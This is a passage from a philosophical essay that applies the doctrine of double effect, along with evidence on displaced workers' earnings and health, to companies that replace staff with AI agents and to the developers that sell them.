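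For some workers, losing pay is very close to being harmed. A person with no savings who loses her pay on Friday may be short of food by Sunday, and it seems artificial to call her hunger a separate event. Fitzpatrick accepts that his account leaves such gray areas, and compares them to dusk, which does not stop us from telling day from night. That is a fair defense of the account, but many of the workers with the most to lose fall into these gray areas.

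### Harms that depend on other people's rules

Some losses come with losing a job because of a rule. In the United States, many people get health insurance through their employer, and a foreign worker's right to stay may depend on the job. Under these rules, losing the job constitutes losing the insurance or the right to stay, rather than merely causing it, so it seems that nobody could intend the job loss without also intending the other loss.

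Fitzpatrick makes an exception for such cases. His example is a teacher who gives a student the failing grade he deserves, knowing that the university makes anyone with a failing grade ineligible for financial aid. The grade constitutes ineligibility, but only because of a convention that other people made and enforce. The teacher can honestly say that the ineligibility is someone else's doing and that he would prevent it if he could. An employer can say the same about a visa rule it dislikes. It has a weaker case with health insurance, since it usually chose the plan and could pay for a few more months of cover.

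Fitzpatrick limits his account to natural relations, and wages are also a matter of convention, so strictly the account does not settle even the question of lost pay. But his reason for the exception does not help the retailer, which itself stops paying its staff, with no third party involved.

The developer is better placed to use this defense, because it can say that it only built the agent and that the retailer decided what to do about the staff. That is a good answer if the developer would be just as willing to sell to retailers that keep all their staff. But the teacher's excuse worked only because he would have prevented the outcome if he could. A developer whose sales forecasts depend on staff losing their jobs would not prevent the replacement if it could, so its answer is a poor one.

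### Doubts about any line

Fitzpatrick's account is one of many attempts to solve the closeness problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. The philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the proposed solutions and judged in 2015 that they fall short.

A criterion of closeness strict enough to condemn the bomber also tends to condemn people whom the doctrine's defenders want to excuse. McMahan describes a woman who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas hold that she can intend to incapacitate him without intending to kill him. But if killing the civilians is too close to making them look dead, then burning a man to death is surely too close to stopping him. Defenders of closeness have to give up one of these judgments or find a difference between the cases.

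Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, proposes dropping the search for a special relation and argues that what a person intends depends on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. By that standard the explorers killed the man in the cave, because nobody would describe what they did in any other way. Most people would also say that a retailer that replaced its support staff with software had put them out of work, but few would say that it had given one of them depression, even if losing the job caused it. Ordinary understanding therefore seems to draw the line in much the same place as Fitzpatrick does. It helps less with the developer, since people will say both that the software company took those jobs and that the retailer did.

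### Using people and getting them out of the way

Quinn tried to avoid the closeness problem by basing the doctrine on how an agent involves his victims, not on whether he intends the harm or something very close to it. In what Quinn called direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement will serve his purpose, and they come to harm from it. In indirect agency, the agent intends no such involvement, or the involvement he intends is not what harms them. The bomber who wants people only to look dead still wants his bombs to land on them, so his agency is direct. Quinn held that harm from direct agency needs a stronger justification than equal harm from indirect agency.

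The retailer's agency is direct by this definition. It deliberately ends 100 people's employment and saves money by doing so, and the loss of their jobs harms them. This counts as direct agency even though the harm itself is of no use to the retailer. The developer that sells a drafting tool to growing retailers has indirect agency, because it involves the staff only in using the tool, and a retailer that later cuts posts does so for its own reasons.

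Under Quinn's distinction, the retailer and the developer of the agent can no longer set the hardship aside, as the plan-failure test allowed, by showing that the saving would survive without it. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless, who were so doubtful about closeness, defend a secular version of the doctrine built on Quinn's distinction.

Fischer and colleagues doubt that Quinn's distinction avoids the problem. In one of their cases, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing on the road there and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. Quinn has to call this direct agency, because Jack sends Sam away for his own purposes and Sam dies as a result. Yet Jack needs only Sam's absence, and his attitude to the death resembles the tactical bomber's. Like Jack, the retailer wants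 people gone and has no use for what happens to them afterwards. If Fischer and colleagues are right about Jack, Quinn's distinction treats the retailer too harshly as well.

McMahan would repair Quinn's account by considering what the agent believes. In his version, an agent who intends some effect on a person is in the same moral position as one who intends harm if he believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause that person significant harm or a high probability of it. The answer therefore depends on the worker. An insurer may reasonably believe that a clerk with a full pension will be all right, but it can hardly believe the same of a younger colleague with no other employer nearby. If a developer's executive has predicted that replaced workers will struggle to find other work, the forecast counts against the developer because the executive has said what he believes.

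McMahan also allows that some factors, such as consent, cancel the objection to intended harm. He suggests that people who take part in games and markets may have implicitly agreed to let others harm them in certain ways, and this might cover much of what firms do to their competitors. Support staff have not obviously agreed to as much as a rival firm has. They know that an employer can end a job, but many took theirs before anyone could have offered the retailer a machine to do the work.

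Quinn drew a further distinction within direct agency. In opportunistic agency, the agent uses the victims, in the sense of benefiting from their presence. In eliminative agency, the agent only removes them as obstacles. Quinn thought opportunistic agency was harder to justify, though not everyone agrees. A quick way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent would have been at least as well off if the victims had never existed. The terror bomber would not, because he needs victims to terrorize the enemy. The explorers in the cave would, because the large man is only an obstacle to them.

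Replacement is closer to the explorers' case. If the retailer had never had any support staff, it could buy the agent and be no worse off, like a new company that starts out with software instead of hiring. But a support worker isn't quite an obstacle, since she and the agent could work side by side. The obstacle is her salary. The retailer used her, with her agreement, for as long as it employed her, and now it proposes to stop. If she feels wronged, it will be because the retailer has come to see her only as a cost.

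### When the workers' own work trains the machine

The case is different if the agent learned the job from the people it replaces. Suppose the retailer has kept two years of its staff's conversations with customers, and the developer trains the agent on them so that it learns how the best of the 100 calm an angry customer or spot a faulty delivery. Without these people, the agent would be much worse or wouldn't exist. The retailer and the developer profit from the staff having been there, and the staff are harmed partly through what they contributed. This is opportunistic agency in Quinn's sense, and of the forms of replacement considered here, it is the hardest to treat as a side effect.

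The people whose work trains the system need not be the people who lose their jobs to it. A developer might train its agent on one retailer's conversations and sell it to a second. The first retailer may keep all its staff, while the second replaces its staff with a system that wasn't trained on their work. No one in either group is harmed by being used, though the total harm may be greater. A developer could even separate the two groups on purpose, which suggests that opportunism can't be the only thing wrong.

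Consent matters a great deal in the single-retailer case. Fischer and colleagues quote the principle on which Quinn rests his view, that if people can be useful to a goal only by losing something their moral rights protect, they should, other things being equal, serve it only voluntarily. Quinn's examples were life, bodily integrity and freedom, and a support worker's claim to her job is much weaker. Still, a developer could follow the principle by telling the staff what the recordings are for, asking their permission and paying them for it. An earlier agreement to let an employer record calls for quality checks does not cover using them to train a worker's replacement.

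A developer can be inconsiderate even if the workers' loss is no part of its plan. Fischer and colleagues describe someone who finds a bomb beside some valuable books and moves it to the far end of the library, onto the table where Mary is working. Her presence does nothing for his plan, so on Quinn's account his agency is indirect. They find his conduct just as hard to justify as if he had sent her to carry the bomb out, partly because her death serves no purpose. A developer that never thinks about the clerks its software will displace resembles him. Bennett similarly said that the tactical bomber treats his victims "as nothing". Fitzpatrick replies that a bomber may take the victims' value very seriously and act only after carefully weighing it against the importance of the target. A developer in Birch's position can give the same reply, but only if he has actually done the weighing.

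### The telephone exchange and the car

In 1891 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, patented an automatic telephone exchange. Until then, operators had connected calls by hand. The usual story is that one local operator was married to a rival undertaker and put Strowger's customers through to her husband. Accounts differ about who she was, and the story may be partly legend. If it is true, Strowger seems to be a clear example of someone who invented a machine to get rid of workers.

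Strowger needed the operator to stop handling his calls. If the telephone company had kept her on full pay to do its accounts, he would still have had everything he wanted. He intended to automate her task, but he could have merely foreseen that operators would lose their pay. He fits Quinn's idea of removing an obstacle better than the retailer does, because the operator did stand between him and his customers. A telephone company that bought automatic exchanges to save on operators' wages had a different plan, which would have failed if the operators had stayed on the payroll.

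Early carmakers sold speed, range and freedom from keeping a stable. Their success ruined carriage builders and harness makers and left grooms and stable hands without work, but these losses were not what made people buy cars. Some rich families taught their coachmen to drive and kept them on as chauffeurs, and the carmaker lost nothing by it. But when a carmaker pointed out that a car cost less than a horse and a groom, the promised saving depended on the customer no longer employing the groom.

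The carriage trades shrank to almost nothing within a few decades, but telephone operators lasted much longer. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, and nearly sixty years later the United States still had hundreds of thousands of operators. Bell, the dominant telephone company, was slow to adopt the machines, and Americans were making far more calls, many of which still needed someone to connect them.

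## Is losing a job to a machine a harm that needs justifying?

Whether the workers' loss is a means or a side effect matters only if somebody has to justify that loss, and many economists and liberal philosophers doubt that anybody does. They would compare the clerk replaced by Alder's software to a baker whose customers prefer the new bakery across the street. On their view, the baker has suffered competitive harm, a loss caused by someone else offering a better or cheaper alternative, and the new bakery's owner does not have to justify it to him.

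John Stuart Mill defended this position in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. But society gives the losers no legal or moral right to be spared, he argued, and it intervenes only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. Mill does not include intending the loss among the reasons to intervene. When two people apply for one post, each knows that if they get it the other must go without, and neither wrongs the other by applying. If job loss works the same way, it doesn't matter that Alder intends to replace the clerks and Birch only foresees it, because neither has deceived or threatened them.

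Economists add that when competition lowers prices, buyers gain what sellers lose. Suppose the old bakery sells 1,000 loaves a week at $5, and the new one forces it to cut its price to $4. The old bakery loses $1,000 a week, but its customers are $1,000 better off. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on other people that passes entirely through prices. They contrast it with factory smoke, which takes away the neighbors' clean air without giving it to anyone else. In an ideal market, other people's gains fully offset losses that pass through prices, and people who start buying bread because it costs only $4 gain as well. On this view, the new bakery does not have to answer for the old one's losses, although the factory should answer for its smoke.

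Both arguments depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. Mill denied the losers a claim because he thought it serves the general interest of mankind for people to pursue their aims undeterred. That reason would no longer apply if machines left most people worse off. He also thought that such conflicts often arise from bad social institutions, so the institutions may need changing even if the winners have done nothing wrong. The economists' sum counts a dollar that a clerk loses the same as a dollar that a customer gains. It also works best when people can insure themselves against bad luck, but clerks cannot buy insurance against twenty years of lower wages.

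### Aiming at a rival's failure

Some people think there are limits on what a competitor may aim at. In *May businesses try to drive competitors out of business?*, the Catholic moral theologian Germain Grisez answers a car dealer who is losing trade to a tire shop in a nearby town that tells customers they need repairs when they don't. The dealer plans to put the shop out of business by helping the county prosecutor collect evidence of the fraud and getting friends in the local media to dramatize the case.

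Grisez tells the dealer that he may not set out to ruin the shop, because a business is a human community, and community is one of the basic goods that nobody may choose to destroy, however much good would come of it. But the dealer may collect the same evidence to stop the fraud. He may hope to gain some trade by it and accept the shop's closure as a side effect. Grisez expects a dealer with this aim to act differently. He would probably speak to the shop's owners first and urge them to repay their customers, and he would leave his media friends out of it. If the dealer does aim to ruin the shop, Grisez also holds him responsible for the losses of its employees and suppliers, which he could have accepted had he only wanted to stop the fraud.

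By this standard, an employer or developer who set out to break up a workplace would act wrongly whatever the savings. But the rule is easy to avoid. The retailer with 100 support staff needs to stop paying their salaries and would not mind if they stayed together as a group, so it can say that it does not intend to break them up. Nearly every firm that would like its rivals to fail can likewise say that it is only trying to sell more. Applied strictly, though, the rule would forbid an owner to close his own loss-making shop, unless he too could describe the closure as a side effect of ending his losses. Grisez's view therefore also faces the closeness problem.

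Monge and Hsieh discuss a case of competition in which the firm's aim is harder to redescribe. McWane dominated the American market for domestically made iron pipe fittings when a smaller firm, Star, entered it in 2009. McWane warned distributors that if they bought domestic fittings from Star, they could lose their rebates and go weeks without supplies. McWane planned to keep Star too small to compete, not to offer a better or cheaper product, and the plan would have failed if Star had prospered anyway. A foundry that found a cheaper way to cast iron and lowered its prices would have gained sales whether or not Star survived.

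In a footnote, Monge and Hsieh consider markets in which one firm's gain must be another's loss. If a region buys exactly 10,000 fittings a year, a foundry can sell an extra one only if a rival sells one fewer, so a rival's lost sale seems to be part of any plan to grow. A defender of the distinction can reply that losing a sale is what it means to lose in a fair contest, and that the honest foundry has no use for its rival's bankruptcy. Likewise, if the retailer's customers ask a fixed number of questions, each one the agent answers is one that no employee will answer. Any successful agent then causes some loss of work, so that loss alone cannot distinguish a fair developer from an unfair one.

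In *Competition Wrongs*, the legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell asks why fair competition wrongs nobody. He quotes two philosophers who answer that the losers had no right to what they lost. Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a person who takes another manufacturer's customers by building a better mousetrap. Ronald Dworkin compares people to swimmers in separate lanes, each of whom may concentrate on his own race even though somebody else must lose. Dworkin calls the loser's harm "bare competition harm" and contrasts it with deliberate harm, in which one person crosses into another's lane.

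Cornell agrees that a firm does not wrong its competitors by offering a better product or price. But he thinks a person can be wronged even if no one violates her rights. When a firm advertises falsely, it breaks a rule that protects the whole public, but an honest competitor who loses customers as a result has a complaint of her own, even though she had no right to keep them. Cornell treats such cases as harms without adequate justification.

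This suggests another way to understand the baker's position. He may have no complaint because his loss never needed justifying, or because fair competition justified it. The difference matters for AI, because a justification can fail. Suppose a developer exaggerates what its agent can do, and the retailer believes it and dismisses the support staff. The agent then gives customers wrong answers. The staff have lost their jobs to a worse product, so neither better service nor honest competition can justify their loss. The retailer has been cheated, but if Cornell is right about competitors, the staff seem to have a complaint too.

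### A clerk and a rival firm

So far the losers have mostly been businesses. A clerk is like a business in some respects, since she sells her labor to her employer. Mill thought goods are cheapest and best when sellers are free and buyers are equally free to go elsewhere, and a retailer that may switch to a cheaper paper supplier might ask why it may not replace its clerks with cheaper software. The clerk probably got her job ahead of other applicants, to whom she owed nothing. People also lose their jobs when a competitor ruins their employer, and few think the competitor must justify itself to them. A clerk whose insurer goes bankrupt because a rival bought Alder's software loses as much as a clerk whose own insurer replaces her with it.

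But a firm has ways to recover that the clerk lacks. A manufacturer that loses customers to a better product can start making that product, but a clerk cannot start settling ten thousand claims an hour. If she learns to supervise the software that does, her employer will need only a few people like her. A shareholder can spread her savings over fifty companies and lose little when one fails, while the clerk has one job and may have spent years learning the systems of an insurer that no longer needs her.

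The insurer also has a relationship with the clerk. It has directed her working days, and it may have encouraged her to move house or turn down another offer. This gives her some claim on the insurer, at least to a serious reason and decent treatment, that the baker does not have on the bakery across the street. She has much less of a claim on Alder, who may never have heard of her. Mill's argument is therefore a better defense of Alder than of the insurer. It is a weaker defense of Alder if she wins the contract by promising the insurer that it can drop its clerks without cost, since she is then encouraging it to ignore what it owes them.

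None of this gives the clerk a right to her job, and an employer with a good reason may end it. But a harm can need justifying even if nobody has a right to be spared it, just as a neighbor who plans noisy building work needs some reason for it. Critics who, like Quinn, apply double effect only to violations of rights will still say that Alder's intention is irrelevant, but they can accept that the clerk's loss counts against the software.

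### From war to business

Double effect developed mainly as a doctrine about killing, and applying it to business may distort it. In *Responsibility in world business*, edited by Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen (2004), Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse argue that the doctrine transfers well, because generals and executives both face strong pressure to do wrong and can both cause harm they foresee but don't want.

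In the same volume, the South African philosopher Deon Rossouw is more cautious. He argues that the purpose of business is to create value, whereas the only legitimate purpose of war is self-defense or a lasting peace. A company may therefore consider its own survival when deciding how much to spend on reducing a harm, although it may have to accept lower profits. He adds that a company must obey the laws of the country where it operates, while an army need not obey the enemy's.

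Another difference Rossouw draws between armies and companies bears more directly on job loss. An army cannot ask the people near a munitions factory about its plans, so it has to judge alone whether the expected deaths are proportionate. A company can consult the people its decisions affect, and Rossouw concludes that it has a duty to, partly because people who decide alone tend to miss what matters to others. A developer cannot consult every worker a future customer might replace, but it can talk to unions or to the staff of the first few companies that try its product. They may raise things the developer had not considered. For example, an insurer's managers may not know that one of their clerks will have to leave the country if she loses her job.

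Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen made consultation the first condition in their version of the principle for business. They also require a company to justify the harm to the people who suffer it, not only to itself. Job loss is their example of a harm that the principle can permit. If keeping everyone on would devastate the company and the national economy, laying people off is proportionate, but letting people die would not be.

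A Polish case in the volume tests that judgment. Polmo Łomianki, a maker of car parts near Warsaw, emerged from the communist economy with about 50% more staff than it needed. In 1995, 402 employees became its shareholders, under a lease that barred them for three years from dismissing more than a tenth of the workforce in group layoffs. They found other ways to cut staff, offering the union's leaders money, cars and better jobs to resign from the union, and moving unwanted workers into worse jobs so that they would leave "at their own request". But they also paid more severance than the law required, organized retraining courses and let older workers retire early. Within two years of the privatization, the company's cash-flow problems had ended and it was making its first profit. It later employed 220 people.

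Julita Sokołowska, the economist who describes the case, concludes that the unemployment was both a side effect and a means, because the company survived by having fewer people to pay. That is awkward for the editors' principle that a harmful side effect must not serve as a means. She responds that dismissals are a legitimate means, though a harmful one, and that otherwise everyone would have lost their jobs. It seems clearer to say that the owners intended to stop paying people and foresaw their hardship, as the retailer did. But this covers only the ordinary dismissals. The owners who made people's jobs worse until they left used their distress as a means, and the company's difficulties do not change that.

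Sokołowska also has a stronger reason than most employers. Polmo Łomianki faced bankruptcy, while the retailer would only forgo $2.5 million a year in savings. If every rival bought the agent and cut prices, the retailer might have to replace its staff to survive. It could then truthfully say so, even though it would have done nothing wrong by waiting until that point.

### Work and its worth

Catholic teaching treats a job as more than a source of income, unlike almost everything above. In his 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II argued that the value of work comes mainly from the person who does it rather than from what that person produces. He wrote that technology can turn from a worker's ally into almost an enemy, as when it takes away the job or the satisfaction of doing it.

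Two Vatican offices applied this tradition to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of January 2025. They warned that using AI to replace workers rather than complement them could enrich a few people and impoverish many. They also repeated Pope Francis's view that the goal of technological progress should not be to replace more and more human work. That view concerns the aim itself, and Mechanize's stated aim plainly conflicts with it.

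Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called for guardrails so that AI would reduce inequality and poverty and improve conditions for workers. MaltaToday's *Pope Leo XIV warns of AI’s threats in new 42,300 word encyclical* reports that he addressed technology companies as well as governments. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the encyclical's presentation at the Vatican on May 25, 2026.

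If work is good for people apart from their pay, ending someone's work is itself a harm, and better severance would not remove it. Alder can then no longer claim to intend only the replacement and merely foresee the harm. The same view counts against the idea that a universal basic income would make full automation harmless, because people would have the money but still lack the work.

A defender of automation can reply that the Church counts more than paid jobs as work. A replaced clerk who looks after her grandchildren or runs a parish food bank is still working in this sense, and she may find it more satisfying than processing claims. The popes have not asked employers to preserve every job. Their teaching counts heavily against replacement as a general goal for the economy, but it gives much less guidance on whether a particular insurer should buy a particular program.

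### What displaced workers lose

People who lose a long-held job often never recover their former earnings. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, studied Pennsylvania workers who left struggling employers after at least six years. Over the long term, these workers earned about 25% a year less than they otherwise would have. Even those who found jobs at similar firms had large losses, so unemployment alone does not explain them. The workers probably earned less partly because they had skills and seniority that counted only with their old employer.

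Losing a job costs workers more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011) estimated in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost about 1.4 years of former earnings if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and about 2.8 years if it was above 8%, with later losses discounted to their present value.

Losing a job can also raise a worker's risk of death. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the employment records of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania to death records. Men who lost their jobs died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year, and the rate was still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If the difference lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would live a year to a year and a half less.

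These findings may not fully apply to workers replaced by machines. The workers studied had held their jobs for years and lost them when their employers shrank or closed, often in declining industries, and few were replaced by a machine. A support worker who has been with a retailer for eighteen months has less to lose than they did.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares American cities before and after their local telephone exchanges switched to dial service between 1920 and 1940. The switch eliminated most operators' jobs in a city almost immediately. Young women who reached working age afterward were as likely as before to find work, because secretarial and restaurant jobs took the place of operator jobs. But ten years after the switch, the women who had been operators when it happened were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be out of work or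 in lower-paid occupations.

The loss from automating the telephone exchanges fell on a fairly small group of workers, whom the telephone company could have named in advance because they were on its payroll. That loss doesn't show up in total employment, so economists who say that workers adjust to automation and workers who say that it ruined them may both be right about the same machine.

The evidence on AI conflicts. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and about 89% said it had not affected labor productivity. Executives may be reluctant to admit to replacing people, but those who had spent heavily on AI had reason to claim that it raised productivity, and few did. The survey covers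 years when AI was far less capable than it was by late 2026, so it is a poor guide to AI's future effects.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a different pattern in August 2025 from the records of a large payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. If the pattern is real, the first people to lose out are applicants whom employers never hired. They resemble Mill's disappointed candidates more closely than a replaced clerk does, because no employer made them a promise. But they may also be the hardest to compensate, since nobody can say which applicants would have got the jobs.

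### Weighing the gains against the losses

Is it proportionate for the retailer to replace its 100 support staff? The retailer saves $2.5 million a year after paying $1.5 million for the agent. If the developer spends $500,000 a year running the agent, it makes $1 million in profit, and the two companies together gain $3.5 million a year.

Suppose each of the staff finds a job that pays $30,000, a quarter less than before. Together they lose $1 million a year, less than a third of what the companies gain. If nobody finds another job, the staff lose $4 million a year and the companies still gain $3.5 million. The country is then $500,000 a year poorer, though everyone who took part in the decision is better off. Whether the product does more good than harm can therefore depend on whether there are other jobs nearby.

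The gains cover the losses as long as the staff earn an average of at least $5,000 a year elsewhere, only an eighth of their old pay. But a person who loses $35,000 a year may lose her home too, so comparing gains with losses is too weak a test to settle whether replacement is fair.

It also matters who receives the $2.5 million. If competition forces the retailer to lower its prices, half a million customers might each save $5 a year. Otherwise, the shareholders keep the money. Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to many people can together outweigh a ruinous loss to a few, so they would not accept the customers' $5 as a justification. Others reply that goods have always become cheaper through small savings like these, and that refusing each one would have kept everyone poor.

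Replacing workers with AI sometimes brings hardly any gain to weigh against their loss. Mark Ma, a business professor whom Tangermann quotes, found that share prices changed by close to zero on average when companies announced layoffs. If the AI does not raise productivity and shareholders do not benefit, almost any loss to the staff is out of proportion to the gain.

The requirement to keep the harm small also affects when the companies should replace the staff. If the retailer's staff fared like the men in the study by Davis and von Wachter, they would lose about $5.6 million in total in a strong economy and $11.2 million in a slump. The companies' gains would match the smaller loss in about 19 months and the larger one in about 38. Waiting for unemployment to fall would halve the harm but delay the savings.

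Notice helps because people can look for work while their employer is still paying them. Three months' notice would cost the retailer up to $1 million in wages, and the retailer would get three more months of work in return. Severance pay helps people who need longer to find a job. Six months' pay for everyone comes to $2 million, which leaves the retailer $500,000 ahead in the first year and $2.5 million ahead in each year after that. On these figures, the retailer would find it difficult to argue that it couldn't afford to compensate its staff.

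Economists often ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The retailer and the developer plainly could do so. But the clerk is better off only if somebody actually pays her. Reichberg and Syse, in the Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen volume, say dealing with the harm a company causes is a matter of strict justice, not philanthropy. If they are right, the retailer should count severance as a cost of the agent, like the license fee.

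Compensation reduces the harm that Alder's plan has to justify, but it does not change what anyone intended. She still plans for insurers to stop paying their clerks, even if she makes them give each clerk a year's salary. A voluntary payment can largely remove the objection to replacing the clerks. If an insurer offers a year's pay to anyone who wants to leave, and enough clerks accept, they have agreed to be replaced. The offer must leave them a real choice, however. At Polmo Łomianki, managers made workers what Sokołowska calls "a proposal with no refusal", and acceptance on those terms does little to answer the objection.

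There is some evidence that managers feel a need to justify layoffs. In *License to Layoff?*, Keum and Meier (2024) studied American states that raised their unemployment benefits between 1977 and 2007. When companies in those states ran into trouble, they laid off more people than they would have without the increase. Keum and Meier attribute this to what they call the moral cost of layoffs, the burden that managers feel when they harm their employees. In their view, better benefits make the harm seem smaller, so managers are more willing to cause it.

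Staff and unions may also resist layoffs less when benefits are good, which could explain some of the effect. But the effect was stronger among chief executives who might be expected to care more about employees, such as those who had risen through the company or ran a family firm. It was weaker where pressure from shareholders or lenders left the executive little choice. This is roughly what one would expect if conscience were part of the explanation. Keum and Meier also used a small-town background and a non-Republican affiliation as signs of concern for employees, but these are only rough measures of conscience.

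The finding does not mean that better benefits are bad for workers. If benefits make job loss less harmful, some layoffs that were disproportionate become proportionate, and a conscientious manager should be readier to make them. But managers may overestimate how much benefits help. In most American states, benefits replace about half of a person's former pay, up to a ceiling, for at most 26 weeks. The earnings losses in Pennsylvania lasted for years, so unemployment insurance would leave most of such a loss uncovered.

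Developers could make the same mistake with their own programs. In July 2025 Microsoft promised schools and nonprofit organizations more than $4 billion in money and technology over five years, largely to teach people about AI. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and build a platform to match them with employers. Such programs may help many people, including some whom AI replaces, but they are open to anyone and do not pay a clerk's rent while she retrains. They also mainly teach people to work with AI, which is of little use to someone whose whole job AI now does.

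Dario Amodei came closer to actual compensation in May 2025, when he suggested that AI companies might pay the government perhaps 3% of their revenue to redistribute. On the $1.5 million that the retailer pays for its agent, this would raise $45,000 a year. Split among the 100 former staff, that would give each of them $450, while those who found new jobs at a quarter less pay lose $10,000 a year. The levy would raise far more in total because it would also cover AI that replaces nobody, but the government would then have to decide who counts as a displaced worker. In the retailer's case, the developer could make that decision unnecessary by writing severance into the contract, since the retailer knows whom it is replacing.

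## Does a developer's intention make the work wrong, or only the developer blameworthy?

Even if severance leaves two companies' former workers equally well off, the companies' aims can differ. Suppose Hawthorn and Rowan sell identical AI agents at the same price, in two countries that are alike in every way that matters. In each country, 50,000 office workers lose their jobs to the agent, and medical researchers use it to find a treatment for a fatal disease. Hawthorn's founders hope to end human work because they think nobody should have to spend a lifetime earning a living. Rowan's founders hope to cure disease and are sorry about the jobs.

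Alder and Birch sold programs that worked differently, so people who judge them differently may be reacting to the programs. Hawthorn and Rowan differ only in what their founders want. For a fair test, losing paid work must itself be bad for these workers, since otherwise Hawthorn intends nothing bad. The treatment must also be valuable enough to justify the job losses if a company merely foresees them, but not if it intends them. The weaker version of double effect then implies that Rowan may release its agent but Hawthorn may not release an identical one.

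### Advice for a pilot

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, found such verdicts very odd. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital, and advisers who reply that it all depends on what he would intend. She asked whether anyone could really think the pilot should decide by "looking inward" for his intention. Hawthorn's board might ask an adviser a similar question. A sensible adviser would want to know how many people will lose their jobs, what the treatment is worth and whether the company could do less damage, but it would be strange for the adviser to ask the board members to examine their hopes.

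Thomson's other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her, and concludes that the intention a person would act on is irrelevant to whether he may act. Her conclusion rests on a broader claim that someone can act wrongly without being at fault, and can be at fault without acting wrongly. Alfred is gravely at fault, but his wife should still get the medicine. By the same reasoning, Hawthorn's founders may deserve criticism, but the patients should still get their treatment.

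T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why so many people think otherwise in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticize how others decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise for money. Afterward, we can say his mistake was treating profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked us beforehand why he should keep his word, we would have said it was because he had promised, not because his motive for breaking it would be money. Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, a review of Scanlon's later book on the subject, gives the reverse case of a tyrant who does what morality demands by sparing an innocent man from torture, but does it purely for the publicity.

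Scanlon thinks people make this mistake about the bombers. The rules of war allow deadly force only for a military objective, and killing civilians to demoralize a country is not one, no matter who orders it or why. A raid on a munitions plant that would also demoralize the public is permissible only if destroying the plant is enough to justify it. For the agents, the question is whether the treatment alone would justify the release. If it would, both companies may go ahead, and if not, neither may.

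This account replaces the question of intention with the question of which benefits count. Scanlon denies that the usefulness of a person's organs can justify letting him die, because each person has a special authority over his own body. Clerks have no comparable authority over an insurer's payroll. So Alder's saving on wages probably counts in her favor, and Scanlon's approach would be much more lenient toward her than double effect is.

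Intention may not even make Alder the worse person. Scanlon reports a doubt of Jonathan Bennett's about this. People's ultimate goals reflect on them, and so does what they will accept to achieve those goals. It is less clear that using a harm to reach a goal reflects worse on them than accepting it as a side effect. Alder and Birch both want cheaper insurance and accept the same 4,000 lost jobs. Hawthorn and Rowan differ more sharply, because ending work is Hawthorn's goal and not just its method.

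### What defenders of intention reply

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) defends double effect, though he says its critics had probably made it a minority view among moral philosophers by then. He thinks Thomson's pilot misleads us. A person who wants to act rightly usually works out what she may do before she forms an intention, so she has no intention to examine yet. The terror bomber already has his reason, so he can ask whether he may drop the bombs in order to kill the children, and the answer is no. Hawthorn's founders can likewise sensibly ask whether they may release the agent in order to end people's jobs.

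The philosopher Frances Kamm has a harder objection. The children will die whichever bomber comes, so what happens to them that they could cite as a reason against the terror bomber's raid in particular? Hawthorn's clerks are in the same position, since Rowan would have put them out of work too.

McMahan answers with a case about killing and letting die. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could shoot her, but the recoil of your only gun would break several of your bones, so you are not morally required to save him. His organs could save several other people, and you worry that she will damage them, so you accept the broken bones and shoot him in the head. He is no worse off than if you had done nothing, yet most people think you may not do it. Kamm and Thomson both accept that killing is often worse than letting die, so they seem to accept that a fact about the agent can make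 an act wrong even when it leaves the victim no worse off. If so, Quinn may be right that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against foreseen harm.

This is a good reply about killing, but it helps the clerks less, since they have no right to their jobs.

Other defenders attack the critics' examples. Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that the cases Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon use contain confounding factors, and that intention can matter once we remove them. Alfred's case certainly differs from those of the agents, because his wife gets better and nobody suffers the harm he intended, whereas 50,000 people lose their jobs to Hawthorn's agent.

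In *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Wołk (2025) largely rejects Ralph Wedgwood's two complaints about Scanlon, but agrees with him that Scanlon's criticism applies only to the absolute version of the doctrine. That is a serious limit here, because only the weaker version plausibly applies to job loss. But Thomson's objection does not seem to depend on the version, since it would be almost as strange to tell the pilot that he needs a rather better reason if he is aiming at the children.

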